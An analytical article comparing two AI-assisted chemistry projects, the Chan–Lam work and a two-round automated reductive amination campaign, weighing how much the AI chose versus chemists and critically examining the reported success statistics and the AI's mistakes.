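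If the AI wrote proposals for five different reactions and a chemist judging the contest picked the best one, the AI would still have proposed the reaction, just as a student proposes a thesis topic that a professor approves. In the Chan–Lam project, it is doubtful that the AI proposed the reaction even in this sense.

According to the preprint, the carbon-linked structure occurs in many drugs and drug candidates, which makes it commercially viable. Сизов suggests that the AI's choice may reflect some sense of what human chemists are after. That is possible, but the authors wrote about the structure's commercial value after the experiments, and the companies had already set out to find commercially valuable ideas. If the prompt asked for something useful to drug companies, the AI was meeting a standard that people had set. GPT-5.4's reasons for choosing sulfonamides raised the same difficulty.

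### The first round fails

On 12 October Maria planned 384 small reactions in half an hour, and chemists then adjusted the plan. The robots ran the reactions two days later, and Maria had analysed the results six days after that.

The first step worked in about two thirds of the reactions, but the nitrogen almost always stayed where it was. Chemists tested the products themselves and found that the solvent in nearly all of the reactions was reacting with the substance meant to remove the nitrogen. The AI had chosen that solvent, and the preprint admits that neither the researchers nor the AI noticed the problem beforehand.

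The news reports differ slightly on how complete the failure was. WATTBA writes that the nitrogen didn't come out properly in any reaction, while Сизов reports that one reaction, which lacked the troublesome ingredient, succeeded. Both could be true if that reaction had a low yield.

In the Chan–Lam project, chemists had foreseen a possible problem like this and removed DMSO, but here they reviewed the plan and missed the problem. Human review therefore isn't a reliable safeguard against such mistakes, at least when the chemistry is unfamiliar. But people did work out what had gone wrong, and if they hadn't, a second round of 384 reactions in the same solvent would probably have failed too.

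An AI might have found the cause from the data, since the one success pointed to the solvent. But a single result out of 384 is easy to dismiss as a measurement error, and the chemists had the advantage of being able to check the products on another instrument.

### The second round

The chemists ran a few experiments by hand and then told the AI to replace the solvent and adjust the other conditions. It planned 1,728 reactions. WATTBA reports that 37 of the 96 combinations of starting materials gave more than 10% of the desired product.

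That looks almost identical to the result for the best TEMPO recipe, which gave yields above 30% for 36 of 96 pairs, but the threshold here was only a third as high. A low threshold is reasonable for a two-step process because the yields of the two steps multiply. If the first step yields 60% and the second 25%, the overall yield is 15%.

The count may be inflated for another reason. The laboratory appears to have tried 18 recipes on each pair, since 1,728 is exactly 18 times 96. If a pair counts as a success when any of its recipes passes 10%, even poor recipes can produce many successes. For example, if each recipe worked on only 3% of pairs, independently of the others, about 42% of pairs would have at least one success. The effect would be weaker in practice because real recipes for the same pair tend to succeed or fail together, but a chemist would still want to know how well the best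 single recipe did. The TEMPO figure, by contrast, refers to one recipe.

The team then repeated seven reactions at a larger scale, and six worked again. The team had picked promising cases, as it had for the first four bench tests of TEMPO, so this result is a poor guide to how often the process works.

WATTBA also reports that 39 of 52 new molecules are missing from the big catalogues of compounds that chemists can order. Chemeurope.com names two of these catalogues, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0, and says the products mostly "do not appear exactly" in them. Such catalogues consist largely of molecules that nobody has made yet but that a supplier expects it could make with dependable reactions. A product's absence therefore suggests that the new process can make molecules that the usual reactions don't, which is useful to a drug company. It doesn't show that the molecule is new to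 science, and the word "exactly" means that the catalogues may contain close relatives.

The automated rounds included 2,112 reactions, about a fifth as many as in the Chan–Lam project. Byrski told XYZ that the Chan–Lam breakthrough came two and a half months after the first prompt, compared with 31 days here. But the earlier project tested four hypotheses in that time, so the speed-up on a single problem may be smaller than it looks.

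### The two projects level by level

| Level of choice | Chan–Lam project | Google DeepMind project |
|---|---|---|
| Field | People | People: they asked for a new reaction |
| Reaction class | Probably people | Probably the AI, after a suggestion about new reagents |
| Aim | People: large-scale manufacturing | People: something new and useful, in one vessel |
| Substrate class | Probably the AI: primary sulfonamides | Probably the AI: amines and aldehydes |
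| Variable to change | The AI: oxidants, after chemists asked for other conditions | First round: unclear. Second round: chemists had the solvent replaced |
| Candidates and amounts | The AI listed the oxidants; unclear who set the amounts | The AI, with corrections by chemists |

The largest difference is in the second row. In three descriptions of the Chan–Lam goal, people named the reaction, but neither news report on the second project mentions people doing so. This is decent evidence that the AI was making a higher-level choice in October than in March. The evidence would be stronger if the prompt were available, because the remark about reagents could have largely determined the AI's choice.

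The AI's choice was smaller than the fourth row suggests. Reductive amination needs an amine and an aldehyde (or a similar compound, a ketone), so choosing the reaction left little choice of substrates. In the Chan–Lam project, GPT-5.4 had to choose the nitrogen partner separately because the reaction accepts many kinds.

At the lower levels, people did at least as much in the second project as in the first. They diagnosed the failure and identified the ingredient that had to be removed. Nobody had to do this for TEMPO, which stood out in the first screen.

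Sizov writes only that the AI helped to identify a promising area for the second project. This is more careful than Molecule.one's claim that the AI "picked" the area in the Chan–Lam project, although "picked" fits the second project better.

The choice of topic also depends on reading the literature correctly, because an idea is only new if nobody has published it. The preprint reports that the AI sometimes misrepresented the papers it cited. In a related failure, GPT-5.4 overlooked earlier evidence on boric acid. An AI that misreads papers can propose a gap that other chemists filled years ago, so somebody has to check before the robots start. WATTBA predicts that if AI becomes more reliable at reading, chemists will mainly be needed to choose which questions are worth studying, although the AI is supposed to have done some of that choosing already in this project.

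### Longer loops and paying customers

Jastrzębski told TechCrunch that AI systems might eventually repeat such cycles thousands of times without help and arrive at an "alien science" that people wouldn't have thought of. He doesn't see this as competition with human scientists, because the process isn't meant to copy theirs.

The October project completed two large rounds, and chemists had to intervene between them. If one round in two needs a chemist for several days, a thousand rounds would need a very large staff. The authors think more computing power would fix some of the AI's shortcomings, but they also say the methods for running it as an agent need improvement.

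Byrski says people have always designed laboratories around people. Automating one part often just exposes a bottleneck next to it. Molecule.one therefore built a laboratory for AI models to use. In October that worked well for laying out the first round of reactions, which took Maria half an hour. Much of the remaining difficulty was in judging the plan beforehand and explaining the results afterwards.

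None of this requires the AI to set the goal. Molecule.one's page for prospective partners lists "Proposing synthesis reactions experiments based on prompts" first among Maria's capabilities, and Byrski describes the product to XYZ as a "scientific problem-solving engine" to be sold in partnership with other companies. One partner, the chemical company W. R. Grace, is working with Molecule.one on new ways to make compounds used in drugs such as Ozempic. Grace needs those compounds, so a system that chose to study something else, such as sulfonamides, would be of little use to it.
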